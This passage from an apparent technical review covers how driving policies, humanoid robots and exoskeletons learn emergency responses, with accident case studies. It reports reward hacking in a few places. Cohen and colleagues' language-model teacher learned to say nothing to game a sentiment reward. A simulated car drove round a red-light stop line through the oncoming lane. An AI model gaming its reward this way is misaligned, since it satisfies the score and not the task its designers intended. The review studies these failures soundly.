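The constraint addresses a problem specific to traffic. Drivers often pull in front of a car that has slowed to let them in, and this usually goes well. Pulling in is therefore common and scores well, but mostly when the other driver gives way. A method that only checks whether pulling in is common would also allow it in front of a driver who is not slowing down.

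Selim and colleagues train a classifier on the car's path and the surrounding traffic to distinguish recorded examples from ones where the policy's path replaces the recorded path. A second classifier uses only the car's path. Subtracting the second score from the first measures how well the path fits what the other drivers were doing, and training penalises a poor fit.

The three policies scored almost the same when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, but differed by up to 4.7 points when those vehicles reacted. The scores are averages over ten checkpoints taken during training, so they may not show how much the results would change if the policies were trained again. On a separate benchmark, the constrained policy scored 51.1 in scenes with jaywalkers, against 43.6 for the best of four rival planners. In scenes where the car had to edge around an obstacle, it scored 51.8,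 against 73.0 for the best rival. A policy that brakes readily but rarely leaves its lane would produce this pattern, though other explanations are possible. The researchers also used the policy to drive a full-size truck on a snowy test track, but they describe those trials without giving measurements.

*Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL* (Noguchi and Yamamoto, 2025) is the only one of these driving studies that tested staged emergencies, using NeuroNCAP, the near-crash test described earlier. Its main policy collided in 29.9% of the emergencies, compared with 38.2% for the best policy trained by imitation alone. The main policy also collided in 51.1% of ordinary scenes, so it was far from competent. The scored data came from driving models with random noise added, which supplied crashes and recoveries that human recordings lack. The result therefore shows that scored data can improve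 on imitation in emergencies, but not that a system can learn better reflexes from human emergencies alone.

The mix of training data also changed which manoeuvre the system learned. The main policy stopped behind a stationary vehicle. A version trained partly on completely random driving swerved around it instead, but collided in 74.7% of the emergencies. Noguchi and Yamamoto suggest that random driving contains so many absurd manoeuvres that carrying straight on looks good by comparison.

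### Penalties for straying from people

Noguchi and Yamamoto also rewarded their policy for matching a human path. For each situation, they blended the nearest recorded human paths into a target, and a weight set how much matching that target counted. They varied the weight and left the rest of the training unchanged:

| Weight on matching the human path | Collisions in staged emergencies |
|---|---|
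| 0 | 87.3% |
| 0.1 | 29.9% |
| 0.2 | 28.1% |
| 0.4 | 35.9% |
| 1.0 | 48.8% |

The policy performed best when it stayed fairly close to what people did without copying them exactly. With no weight on matching people, it probably favoured untried actions whose values were overestimated. Too much weight limited what it could learn from the score.

A more general version subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

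KL(policy ‖ human) = Σ policy(a|s) × log[policy(a|s) ÷ human(a|s)], summed over all actions

If people brake 89% of the time and steer 11%, a policy that always brakes has a divergence of 0.12 from human behaviour, and one that always steers has a divergence of 2.2. The divergence grows without limit as the probability that a person would choose the policy's action approaches zero. This blocks wild manoeuvres, but it also discourages some of the departures from human behaviour that designers most want. No person brakes a tenth of a second after a car begins to drift, so a policy that did would incur a very large penalty.

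*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that such penalties can also fail to block bad actions. Designers cannot measure a policy's distance from real people in every situation, so they measure its distance from a model trained to predict people. In a new situation, that model must give some probability to actions that no person would take, because its data do not rule them out. Suppose no driver would ever accelerate towards an oncoming car, but the model gives this a probability of 2%. A policy that always accelerates then has a divergence of only 3.9 from the model, although its divergence from real drivers is infinite. If a flaw in the reward favours accelerating, the penalty may be too small to prevent it.

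Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours simple ones. If an unprecedented event and the goal are both simple to describe, then after the event some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward while diverging little from the predictor. The limit on that divergence does not depend directly on the amount of training data. More data makes simple new events rarer, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets.

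They also trained a language model to play a teacher. They rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive, and capped its total divergence from the original model over each conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty exchange got a safe, neutral score. Switching to silence used up much of the permitted divergence at the start, and staying silent afterwards added little more. A separate language model judged the original teacher better than the trained one in 85% to 89% of comparisons.

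There are good reasons not to apply this result directly to driving. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their idealised predictor is unrealistic and that their experiment supports only parts of the theory. Their argument also depends on the highest rewards coming from behaviour that designers don't want. That is a serious risk in open-ended tasks, but a smaller one in a two-second conflict where the reward mostly measures collisions. The simplest response in traffic is often to brake hard, which does less harm than most simple mistakes. In the staged emergencies, keeping the policy close to human paths clearly helped. However, the policy's training data came from the same simulator, so those tests do not show how it would behave in a situation unlike anything in the data, which is the case that worries Cohen and colleagues.

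The proposed remedy is a more cautious model of people, which combines several plausible models by giving each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Where the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If the true human policy is among the plausible models, an action that people would never take gets a probability of zero. Nobody yet knows how to build this at a practical scale. A driver with two seconds left also has no time to answer a question, so the designers of a car that used the method would have to choose a default manoeuvre for those moments in advance.

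## Explicit objectives in driving: rewards, rules and emergency braking

Behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning both keep a system close to what people have already tried. With an explicit objective, the system can look for any action that scores well, including one that no driver has taken. Its behaviour then depends heavily on the designers' choices. For example, a slightly higher penalty for leaving the lane can make a car brake instead of swerving.

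### Adding penalties to imitation

In 2022, Lu and colleagues combined a reward with imitation. They used over 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes, and trained a policy in simulation to

maximise (expected total reward) + λ × (average log π(a|s) over the recorded actions)

The second term is behaviour cloning, weighted by λ. The reward has more influence in rare situations than in common ones, because the policy has fewer recorded actions to match.

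The reward has two parts. One is the collision penalty described earlier, which starts when another vehicle is less than a metre away. The other penalises leaving the road. If *x* is the car's distance beyond the road edge in metres (negative while the car is on the road), then

off-road reward = −(1 + *x*), limited to between −2 and 0

The penalty therefore starts one metre inside the edge and stops growing one metre outside it.

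The table shows how often each policy hit something or left the road, and how far it drove compared with the human driver. In "closed-loop imitation", the policy practises in the simulator and learns to stay near the recorded path. All four policies trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, all scenes |
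|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Reward and imitation | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined policy failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation and 55% less often than behaviour cloning. Across all scenes, closed-loop imitation did slightly better, though the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. The reward seems to help most where human examples are scarce, as Lu and colleagues expected. Some of the improvement may have come from the combined policy driving less far.

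The policy trained on reward alone swerved more than people do and accelerated abruptly. Neither part of the reward penalised such harsh control. In one scene the policy slowed down inside an intersection, and another vehicle hit it from behind.

Lu and colleagues also sorted a sample of failures by type, 40 from the combined policy and 40 from closed-loop imitation. In 15 of the combined policy's failures, a replayed vehicle ran into the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. Closed-loop imitation had six of these. A real driver in the replayed vehicle might have braked, so the test probably overstates how dangerous it is to depart from human behaviour. The reward had no term for lanes, and another seven of the combined policy's failures involved moving into another lane, compared with none for closed-loop imitation.

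### How the weights choose between braking and swerving

The same reward has some odd consequences in an emergency. At each time step, it subtracts 1 for touching another vehicle and 2 for being a metre off the road. The collision penalty also doesn't depend on speed, so a touch at 5 km/h gets the same penalty as a crash at 50 km/h. Once contact is certain, braking to soften the impact gains the policy little reward.

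Suppose a designer wants to do better in the case of the oncoming car, where both cars are travelling at 50 km/h and are 56 metres apart. As before, there is a 60% chance that the other car keeps coming. If it does, and the automated car starts braking after half a second at 6 metres per second squared, the cars still collide, but at a closing speed of 59 km/h instead of 100. Crash energy grows with the square of closing speed, so this crash has about 35% of the energy of the full-speed one. If we count the harm of a full-speed crash as 1 and treat harm as proportional to energy, the expected harm is 0.6 for carrying on and 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 for braking. Suppose swerving onto the shoulder has an expected harm of 0.10, since something may be standing there.

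The designer adds up three costs:

cost = (collision weight × expected harm) + (lane weight, if the car leaves its lane) + (harshness weight, if it brakes or steers hard)

| Weights: collision, lane, harshness | Carry on | Brake | Swerve | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 5, 5 | 60 | 26 | 20 | Swerve |
| 100, 20, 5 | 60 | 26 | 35 | Brake |
| 100, 5, 50 | 60 | 71 | 65 | Carry on |

The system ranks swerving above braking when the lane weight is below 0.11 times the collision weight, and braking above carrying on when the harshness weight is below 0.39 times the collision weight. All three rows describe the same road and car, and each set of weights can look reasonable until someone works out what the car would do in an emergency.

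The choice can also change suddenly as the situation changes. With the weights in the first row, braking has a lower expected penalty than swerving once the chance that the other car keeps coming falls below about 43%. Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, argue that learned policies handle such switches badly because a neural network tends to give similar outputs in similar situations. Near the switching point, it may produce half a swerve. They trained separate imitation policies for timid and aggressive driving, and used reinforcement learning only to choose between them.

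Researchers define the harm of a collision in different ways. In *How to Brake?* (2025), a study of emergency braking, the penalty grows with the square of the speed difference, and the system considers the vehicle behind as well as the one in front. A car with that objective may brake less hard to avoid being hit from behind. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) makes the penalty proportional to 1 + 0.1*v*, where *v* is the car's speed in metres per second. Under this formula, slowing from 20 to 10 metres per second before impact cuts the penalty by only a third, although it cuts the car's kinetic energy by three quarters.

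Designers can also tune the weights by experiment. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) varied them one at a time for a car that has to avoid an obstacle while sliding. Raising the penalty meant to keep the car stable made the system worse at avoiding collisions, probably because it discouraged the corrective steering the car needed. Experiments like this can find the weights that prevent the most crashes in a simulator, but they can't determine how much risk a car may shift from its passengers to someone on the shoulder.

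### Reinforcement learning after imitation

By 2026, many developers trained driving policies in two stages. The policy first learns from recorded drivers, then improves through rewards, comparisons between manoeuvres or a stronger teacher. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods. In a simulator, the policy can try an unusual swerve and learn from the result, so training depends less on the pessimism about untried actions that offline methods rely on.

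The second stage works only if the policy tries useful manoeuvres and its training scenes include conflicts. Yang and colleagues point out that a policy that has just been trained by imitation stays close to its demonstrations, and that in routine scenes all its attempts score about the same, so it learns little. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving*, found that a policy learned more from scenes built around particular conflicts, such as a car ahead braking, than from ordinary simulated traffic.

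RAD-2, a system from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Horizon Robotics, uses one network to propose many paths and another to rank them. The first learns from recorded driving, and the second learns by reinforcement learning from how the drive turns out. In *RAD-2*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report 56% fewer collisions than strong planners that use the same type of path generator. They also used feedback from the simulator to improve the proposals, but adjusted only the car's speed along each path, because changing the whole path made training unstable. RAD-2 can therefore learn to brake earlier than people do, but it can only swerve along paths it learned to propose by imitation.

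Many of these systems are still trained to stay close to human driving while they learn from rewards. The reward in *Apollo World* (2026) penalises collisions, small clearances and slow progress, but also any deviation from the recorded motion. Two imitation terms remain active during this stage, and a Kullback–Leibler penalty keeps the policy near its earlier version. Like the penalties in offline reinforcement learning, these constraints discourage reactions that no person would have.

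*Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning after imitation often plateaus because it depends on the imitation policy it started from. The paper instead trains the imitation and reinforcement-learning parts side by side, and reports that the result could even correct poor choices by human experts. *OPTED* (2026) uses the reward to train a separate teacher by reinforcement learning on a simple map of the scene. The teacher then corrects a camera-based policy as it drives in simulation. Driving scores rose by a factor of 1.6 for one policy and 9.5 for another, and in controlled comparisons the method stayed closer to human driving than direct reinforcement learning did.

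A system that chooses paths by score can still fail on things the score leaves out. *AXE* (2026) describes an entry in a simulated driving competition that scores paths on collision avoidance, staying on the road, progress and similarity to human driving. Its developers warn that it can drive through a red light, because its training labels didn't include the state of traffic lights, and that it may drive less smoothly than a person.

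### Learning to drive without human data

In self-play, a driving policy learns in a simulation where every other vehicle runs a copy of it. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple used self-play to train a policy called Gigaflow on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, with no recordings of human driving (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). Training took under ten days on one eight-processor machine.

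Designers' ideas of good driving still shaped the result. The reward covers reaching the destination, avoiding collisions, staying on the road and in lane, driving comfortably and obeying red lights, among other things. In each episode, the simulator gives every vehicle its own random weights for these terms, so some drive cautiously and a few drive against the traffic. Vehicles cannot see each other's weights. To teach the policy to cope with erratic drivers, the researchers also had up to 5% of vehicles occasionally fail to see others and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

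Gigaflow then beat specialist systems on three established benchmarks, including two built from recordings of real traffic. In one test, it briefly entered the oncoming lane to escape a car that was speeding up behind it. In another set of 44,097 scenes, it had 187 collisions. The researchers judged only five of these to be both avoidable and its own fault. They attributed more than half of the 187 to simulated vehicles that behaved in ways no driver could handle, such as swerving straight into the car. But those are also emergencies, and the researchers don't report checking whether the car could have escaped each one.

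In a long simulation, Gigaflow averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents. This figure is not comparable with the average for human drivers in the United States, which is about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. Every other vehicle in the simulation ran on the same policy with its weights set to favour safety, and people do not report every crash to the police.

Gigaflow was also never trained to brake as hard as a real car can. Its simulator limits braking to 5 metres per second squared and sideways acceleration to 4, while a car with good tyres on a dry road can brake at 8 or more. During training it chose an action only every 0.3 seconds. It is therefore probably better at avoiding conflicts than at reacting in the last second before a crash.

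In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues trained a policy for the last second before a collision. In a racing simulator, it learned to drive as fast as possible while dodging oncoming cars at the limit of its tyres' grip. The reward contains no collision penalty, but a crash ends the race, so the policy earns no further reward. They then tested the policy on one-tenth-scale cars without retraining it. In a head-on conflict, it avoided a collision in six trials out of ten, compared with one in ten for a planner that calculates each manoeuvre from a model of the car. In conflicts from the sides, it succeeded in one more trial out of ten than the planner.

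The planner's simplified model of steering seems a likelier cause of its poor result than the slow computation that Sivashangaran and colleagues blame. The planner needed 13.2 milliseconds per decision and the policy only 0.2, but the cars drove at 1 metre per second, so the planner's car moved just over a centimetre during each decision. The experiment shows that a learned swerve can work on real hardware, but with ten trials per scenario at walking pace, it provides little evidence about full-size cars.

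Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu in Estonia, and their policies did much worse. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a stop line when the light was red, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection. Their policy sometimes drove round the line through the oncoming lane, which accounted for 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed.

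They had also left out any penalty for running stop signs. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they reviewed, the policy drove through when it had nobody to give way to. Human drivers do much the same, but this policy was trained without human driving data. A rolling stop in an automated car is therefore weak evidence that the car copied people, because a system rewarded for progress and not penalised for running stop signs can develop the same habit.

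### What half an hour of human driving adds

Self-play can also produce driving that works among copies of the policy but is dangerous around people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with a reward of +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. It drove very fast, squeezed through narrow gaps and swerved around other cars. They then trained a second policy with the same reward and a penalty for departing from a model of human drivers, which they had behaviour-cloned from 30 minutes of driving.

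Among replayed human traffic, the rate of at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to 0.7% of scenes. In a comparison of collision severity, the share of collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The second policy took an average of 64 time steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 for the first.

Testing in replayed traffic favours human-like driving because the other cars repeat the paths they took around a human driver. But the collision rate also fell from 1.0% to 0.2% when the same policy controlled all the cars, so the test method can't explain the whole improvement.

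The improvement almost certainly didn't come from copying human emergency reflexes. At the rate in the 100-Car study, 30 minutes of driving would contain about 0.01 near-crashes, so the recordings would probably include none even if they were ten times as eventful. The policy learned pace, following distance and giving way from people, all of which keep a car out of emergencies. It relied on about 60 years of simulated practice for the rest. In the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault collision rate was still 2.1% to 2.8%, although in some of them another car cut in so abruptly that almost no escape was physically possible.

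The amount of practice may matter more than whether the other cars learn too. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play, in which the other cars also learn, with training in which only one car learned, and found no consistent advantage for self-play. Practice helps with recovery from mistakes. In an example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), two policies start near the road edge. The one trained by self-play slows down and steers back into its lane, while the behaviour-cloned one drifts off the road.

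### A minimum distance and a prescribed response

Designers can also write the response themselves instead of leaving a system to learn one. The best-known set of such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. It defines a safe distance for each situation and a response that a car must make when the distance becomes too short. For one car following another, the distance is

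minimum gap = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b* − *u*² ÷ 2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *u* is the speed of the car in front and *ρ* is the response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car in front brakes as hard as it ever would, at *B*. The car behind speeds up at *a* throughout its response time and then brakes at *b*, its guaranteed minimum braking. The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers during its response time, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. When the gap is too short, the car behind has until the end of its response time to start braking at *b* or harder, and must continue until the gap is safe again.

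For two cars travelling at 100 km/h, with *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum gap is 35 metres if the response time is half a second and 54 metres if it is one second, which is closer to a human driver's response. The car following five metres behind in the earlier example is far too close under RSS, even though its time to collision is infinite. The rule therefore contributes mainly to conflict avoidance, by removing the common human habit of following too closely.

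RSS guarantees that no collisions will happen if every road user follows it, but many emergencies begin when someone doesn't. When two cars approach head-on, RSS requires both to brake, but a driver who has drifted over the line while looking at a phone will not. The automated car can brake correctly and still be hit. RSS also requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. The car may therefore swerve, but it has to predict whether swerving is safe, which is the hard part of the problem.

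The result also depends on numbers that people choose. If *B* is too low, the gap will be too short when the car in front brakes harder than that. If *B* is too high, the gap will be so large that other drivers keep pulling into it.

Some developers use rules to check a learned policy. PlusAI (2026), which makes software for self-driving trucks, describes a planner that proposes several paths and a separate safety layer that screens them for collisions and violations of other basic constraints. This layer can reject a dangerous path, but it can't supply a safe one if the planner proposes none.

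### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the designed reflex that most drivers are likely to encounter. It applies the brakes when its sensors detect an imminent crash and the driver hasn't responded enough, but it normally does not steer.

Steering can often avoid a crash later than braking can. If a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *v* and can brake at *b*, it must start braking when the time to collision is at least

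*v* ÷ 2*b*

To move sideways by a distance *y* with sideways acceleration *s*, it must start steering when the time to collision is at least

√(2*y* ÷ *s*)

The time needed to avoid a collision by braking grows with speed, but the time needed to avoid it by steering does not. With *b* = 8 metres per second squared, *y* = 2 metres and *s* = 5 metres per second squared, both are about 0.9 seconds at 50 km/h. At 100 km/h, the car must start braking 1.7 seconds ahead but can still steer clear if it starts 0.9 seconds ahead.

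At high speed, if AEB brakes early enough to stop, it will sometimes brake for a driver who was about to steer round the obstacle, but if it brakes only once the driver can no longer steer clear, it can only make the crash less severe. An automatic swerve at that point might avoid the crash, but the system would have to confirm that the next lane was free, and swerving on a false alarm can cause a head-on crash. Braking on a false alarm usually causes only a sudden stop, though that can be dangerous with another car close behind.

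Automatic emergency braking (AEB) does what most surprised drivers do, which is brake, but does it better. The drivers on NHTSA's test track built up their braking slowly, and most never braked as hard as the car could. AEB does not need to start gently. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, found in 2017 that cars with forward-collision warning and AEB had 50% fewer police-reported crashes into the back of another vehicle than cars without them. This is probably the strongest real-world evidence that a designed response can improve on a human one. The improvement is in the timing and force of braking, and the finding doesn't show that braking was the best choice.

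A learned system can also be limited to controlling speed. The research system in *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) controls only the accelerator and the brake, so it cannot learn to swerve, however its designers weight the reward. Its safety penalty grows with *v*²/*d*, where *v* is the car's speed and *d* is the distance to the obstacle. Stopping within *d* takes a deceleration of *v*²/(2*d*), so the penalty grows with how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision.

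### Tempe, 2018: a deliberate delay

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It did not recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 43 mph.

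The software then held back its response for one second. Uber's developers had built in this delay, which they called action suppression, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

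The designers had weighted harshness so heavily in the cost table that the system carried on. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would still have hit her at roughly 17 mph, not counting the time the brakes take to reach full force. The delay therefore accounts for much of the impact speed but not for the whole failure. The software lost most of the available time because it failed to identify what it had detected.

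The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond and then braked at the same rate would have needed to notice Herzberg about 2.9 seconds before the impact. The operator was looking down at a phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors.

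A simpler designed response might also have worked. The Volvo had its own AEB, which Uber had switched off while the test software was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The design that failed in Tempe delayed its response to avoid false alarms and relied on a person who had stopped paying attention.

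### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over after a crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

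In its recall report to NHTSA, Cruise said the car moved because its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The system was designed to leave the traffic lane after some collisions, so that the car wouldn't block the road or be hit again. That is sensible after a minor scrape, but here the software had not detected the person under the car.

The emergency braking before the impact should be judged separately from the later decision to pull over. The braking happened in an instant, and a faster or slower response might have changed the first impact. Before pulling over, the car had stopped, and nothing forced it to move again at once. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise's lawyers, concluded in a 2024 report that an alert human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

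An ordinary driver who had just seen a person disappear under the front of the car would very probably have kept the car still and got out to look, although not everyone reacts that way, and the driver who first hit the pedestrian left the scene. People do this from a general understanding that somebody may be hurt, without needing a rule for each type of impact. A policy trained only on recordings of ordinary driving might not have learned to do it either, because those recordings contain almost no examples of what drivers do after running somebody over.

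The consequences of the two options were also very unequal. If the car had stayed put after a minor scrape, it would have blocked a lane until somebody came to move it. Instead, it misjudged the crash, moved, and injured a person further. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would remain stationary after a similar collision.

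## Robots: falling, contact and reactions faster than a person's

Robots differ from people in weight, materials, joints and speed, so a movement that protects a falling person may break a robot. A robot also need not share the delay that nerves impose on people. In driving, a human's reaction at least suits the machine, because a car has the same brakes, tyres and steering whether a person or a computer drives it.

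### How people fall

A person who trips usually puts out their hands, bends their knees and tries to keep their head off the ground. *Injuries from falls by older adults in long-term care captured on video* covers 2,388 falls by 658 residents with a mean age of 84. The hip or pelvis hit the ground in about 95% of falls and the head in about 35%. A blow to the head caused an injury there 40% of the time, compared with 11% or less for any other body part. The researchers conclude that residents mostly land on the parts that best withstand an impact. Some of this may be due to mechanics rather than self-protection, since a person who simply collapses would often land on the hip too.

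People can also learn to fall better than they do by instinct. *Fall Injury Avoidance Strategy Scale (FIAS)* lists squatting, rolling, using the arms and tucking in the chin as protective movements, and cites evidence that teaching them to older people reduces impact forces and blows to the head. Much of this evidence comes from staged falls. In one experiment, *Age-Related Differences in Head Impact during Experimentally Induced Sideways Falls*, the participants knew they were going to fall, and the researchers could not say how closely the falls resembled real ones.

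### Why a humanoid may need a different response

Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the differences between people and humanoid robots that matter in a fall. People have soft tissue that heals, and will sacrifice an arm to save their head, whereas a humanoid robot is mostly rigid metal and one broken wrist can put it out of service.

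Softness helps because it makes the impact last longer:

average force = mass × speed ÷ stopping time

If a 40 kg body hits the floor at 3 metres per second and stops in 10 milliseconds, the average force is 12,000 newtons. If it stops in 50 milliseconds, the average is 2,400 newtons. Flesh provides some of that extra time as it compresses, but a metal robot has to gain it by moving its joints.

Shi and colleagues trained a policy in simulation for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. In early experiments they rewarded it for bracing with its arms, as people do. The policy learned to push its arms straight against the ground, which would probably have broken the joints of a real robot. They penalised impact forces and overloaded joints instead, with extra protection for the head, torso and pelvis. The robot then bent its arms into a triangle that distributed the load over several joints,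 and spread its legs to lower its body.

### Training a robot to fall

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, used the same robot and gave each body part its own price. For all the parts touching the ground, the main penalty is

average of (sensitivity × excess force) + 0.3 × the largest of these values

Excess force is the contact force beyond the part's own weight. Sensitivity is 1,000 for fragile parts such as the head and hands, 1 for the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. One newton of excess force on a hand therefore adds as much to the penalty as 2,000 newtons on the torso. Separate penalties cover overloaded joints and motors.

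The policy takes over from the walking software only when a second network predicts that a fall is unavoidable. That network gives 0.41 seconds of warning on average and wrongly flags 0.06% of stable moments. A version trained to flag falls earlier gives 0.70 seconds but wrongly flags 0.16%. Uber's developers faced a similar trade-off, but here a false alarm makes a walking robot drop to the floor. The network checks 50 times a second, so an error rate of 0.06% would mean a false alarm about every 33 seconds if the errors were evenly spread. Ordinary walking should produce fewer, because the researchers had disturbed the simulated walks with pushes, trips and faults. When they pushed the real robot, they saw no false alarms.

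Meng and colleagues compared four responses in over 5,000 simulated falls:

| Response to the fall | Peak contact force | Peak joint torque | Contact with protected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 N | 613 N·m | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 N | 402 N·m | 82% |
| Let the joints give way against resistance (damping) | 3,138 N | 304 N·m | 56% |
| Learned fall policy | 1,279 N | 132 N·m | 0.7% |

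The paper's main result is that the learned policy reduced contact force by 68% compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk. Compared with damping, which takes no training, the reduction was 59%. For the real robot, the researchers report only peak impulse (force added up over a short time), which was 22% lower than with damping. They give no contact forces or repair costs for the real falls, so the evidence that the policy prevents damage comes mainly from simulation.

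Some of the movements the policy learned resemble those that instructors teach people. It usually pulled in its legs so that its lower body landed first, and in sideways falls it rotated to land on its torso. But it also braced on its elbows while flipping its hands up out of the way, and sometimes turned its waist 180 degrees, which no person can do. Lowering the body helps both people and robots because it shortens the fall, but landing on the hands makes sense only if the hands matter less than what they protect.

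Engineers can also make the robot's body more like a person's. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes a humanoid that had soft protectors and absorbed forward falls with its knees and upper limbs, much as people do. Plain reinforcement learning often failed to find a stable way to fall, and the researchers expect to need larger and more varied sets of demonstrations. Imitation may therefore still help a robot find a good response, especially if its body can withstand the same impacts as the demonstrator's.

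### Acting before the human reflex

*Exoskeletons need to react faster than physiological responses to improve standing balance* (Beck, Shepherd and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether a faster reaction helps people keep their balance. Participants stood on a platform in boots with a motor at each ankle. When the platform jerked backwards, they pitched forward and had to push down with the front of their feet to stay upright. This natural push starts about 130 milliseconds after the platform moves, mostly because nerves take time to carry and process signals.

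The boots added a push in the same direction, rising to 30 newton-metres and then fading. The push started either 68 or 171 milliseconds after the platform moved, and was otherwise identical. For each timing, the researchers estimated how far the platform had to move to make a participant lose balance half the time. Without help, the average was 23.3 centimetres. The early push raised this average by 9%, or about two centimetres. The late push made no statistically significant difference.

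Beck and colleagues thought an early push from an exoskeleton might disrupt the sensations that trigger the wearer's own response, but it reduced the first burst of calf-muscle activity by only 18%.

The experiment included only ten healthy young adults, and the researchers excluded one who had crouched in advance. The late push began about 40 milliseconds after the natural one, and the researchers acknowledge that closer timing might have helped. Still, the experiment is unusually clear evidence about a human limit, because only the timing of the push differed. The early push did what the wearer's body was about to do, so the gain came from copying the human action without the human delay.

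Kim, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *More isn't always better*, found that an early push of 15 newton-metres reduced how far all ten participants swayed, by 7% on average. Doubling the push helped five of them further, made no difference to three and made two worse. People with better balance seemed to gain less from the stronger push, perhaps because it interfered with a response that already worked well. The data come from the same larger study as Beck and colleagues', so they don't independently confirm that early help works.

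Copying people can still be useful in an exoskeleton. *Cooperative ankle-exoskeleton control can reduce effort to recover balance after unexpected disturbances* describes ankle assistance for walking that imitates how healthy people adjust their push to the size of a disturbance. This result is compatible with that of Beck and colleagues, because its measure of success was the wearer's effort, whereas they measured the largest disturbance people could withstand.

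### Hesitation learned from an operator

Many robots learn to handle objects by copying people who steer them by remote control, and they can end up even slower than those people. *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), from the American robotics company Physical Intelligence, reports that operators took a median of 2.9 seconds (146 time steps at 50 steps a second) to plug in an Ethernet cable, while a policy trained on their demonstrations took 4.6 seconds (228 steps).

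Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *RL Token* that the policy often approached the port, backed off slightly, adjusted its position and tried again, sometimes repeatedly. Operators doing precise work through a robot's arms may well have hesitated in the same way. But the extra 1.7 seconds must come from the copying, probably because the policy made small errors and had to correct them.

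Physical Intelligence says that demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that reliable work at human speed is much harder. Its model π∗0.6 therefore also learns from its own attempts. It is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained it in repeated rounds:

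1. The robot attempts the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Sometimes an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Each step costs one point, and a failed attempt costs many more.
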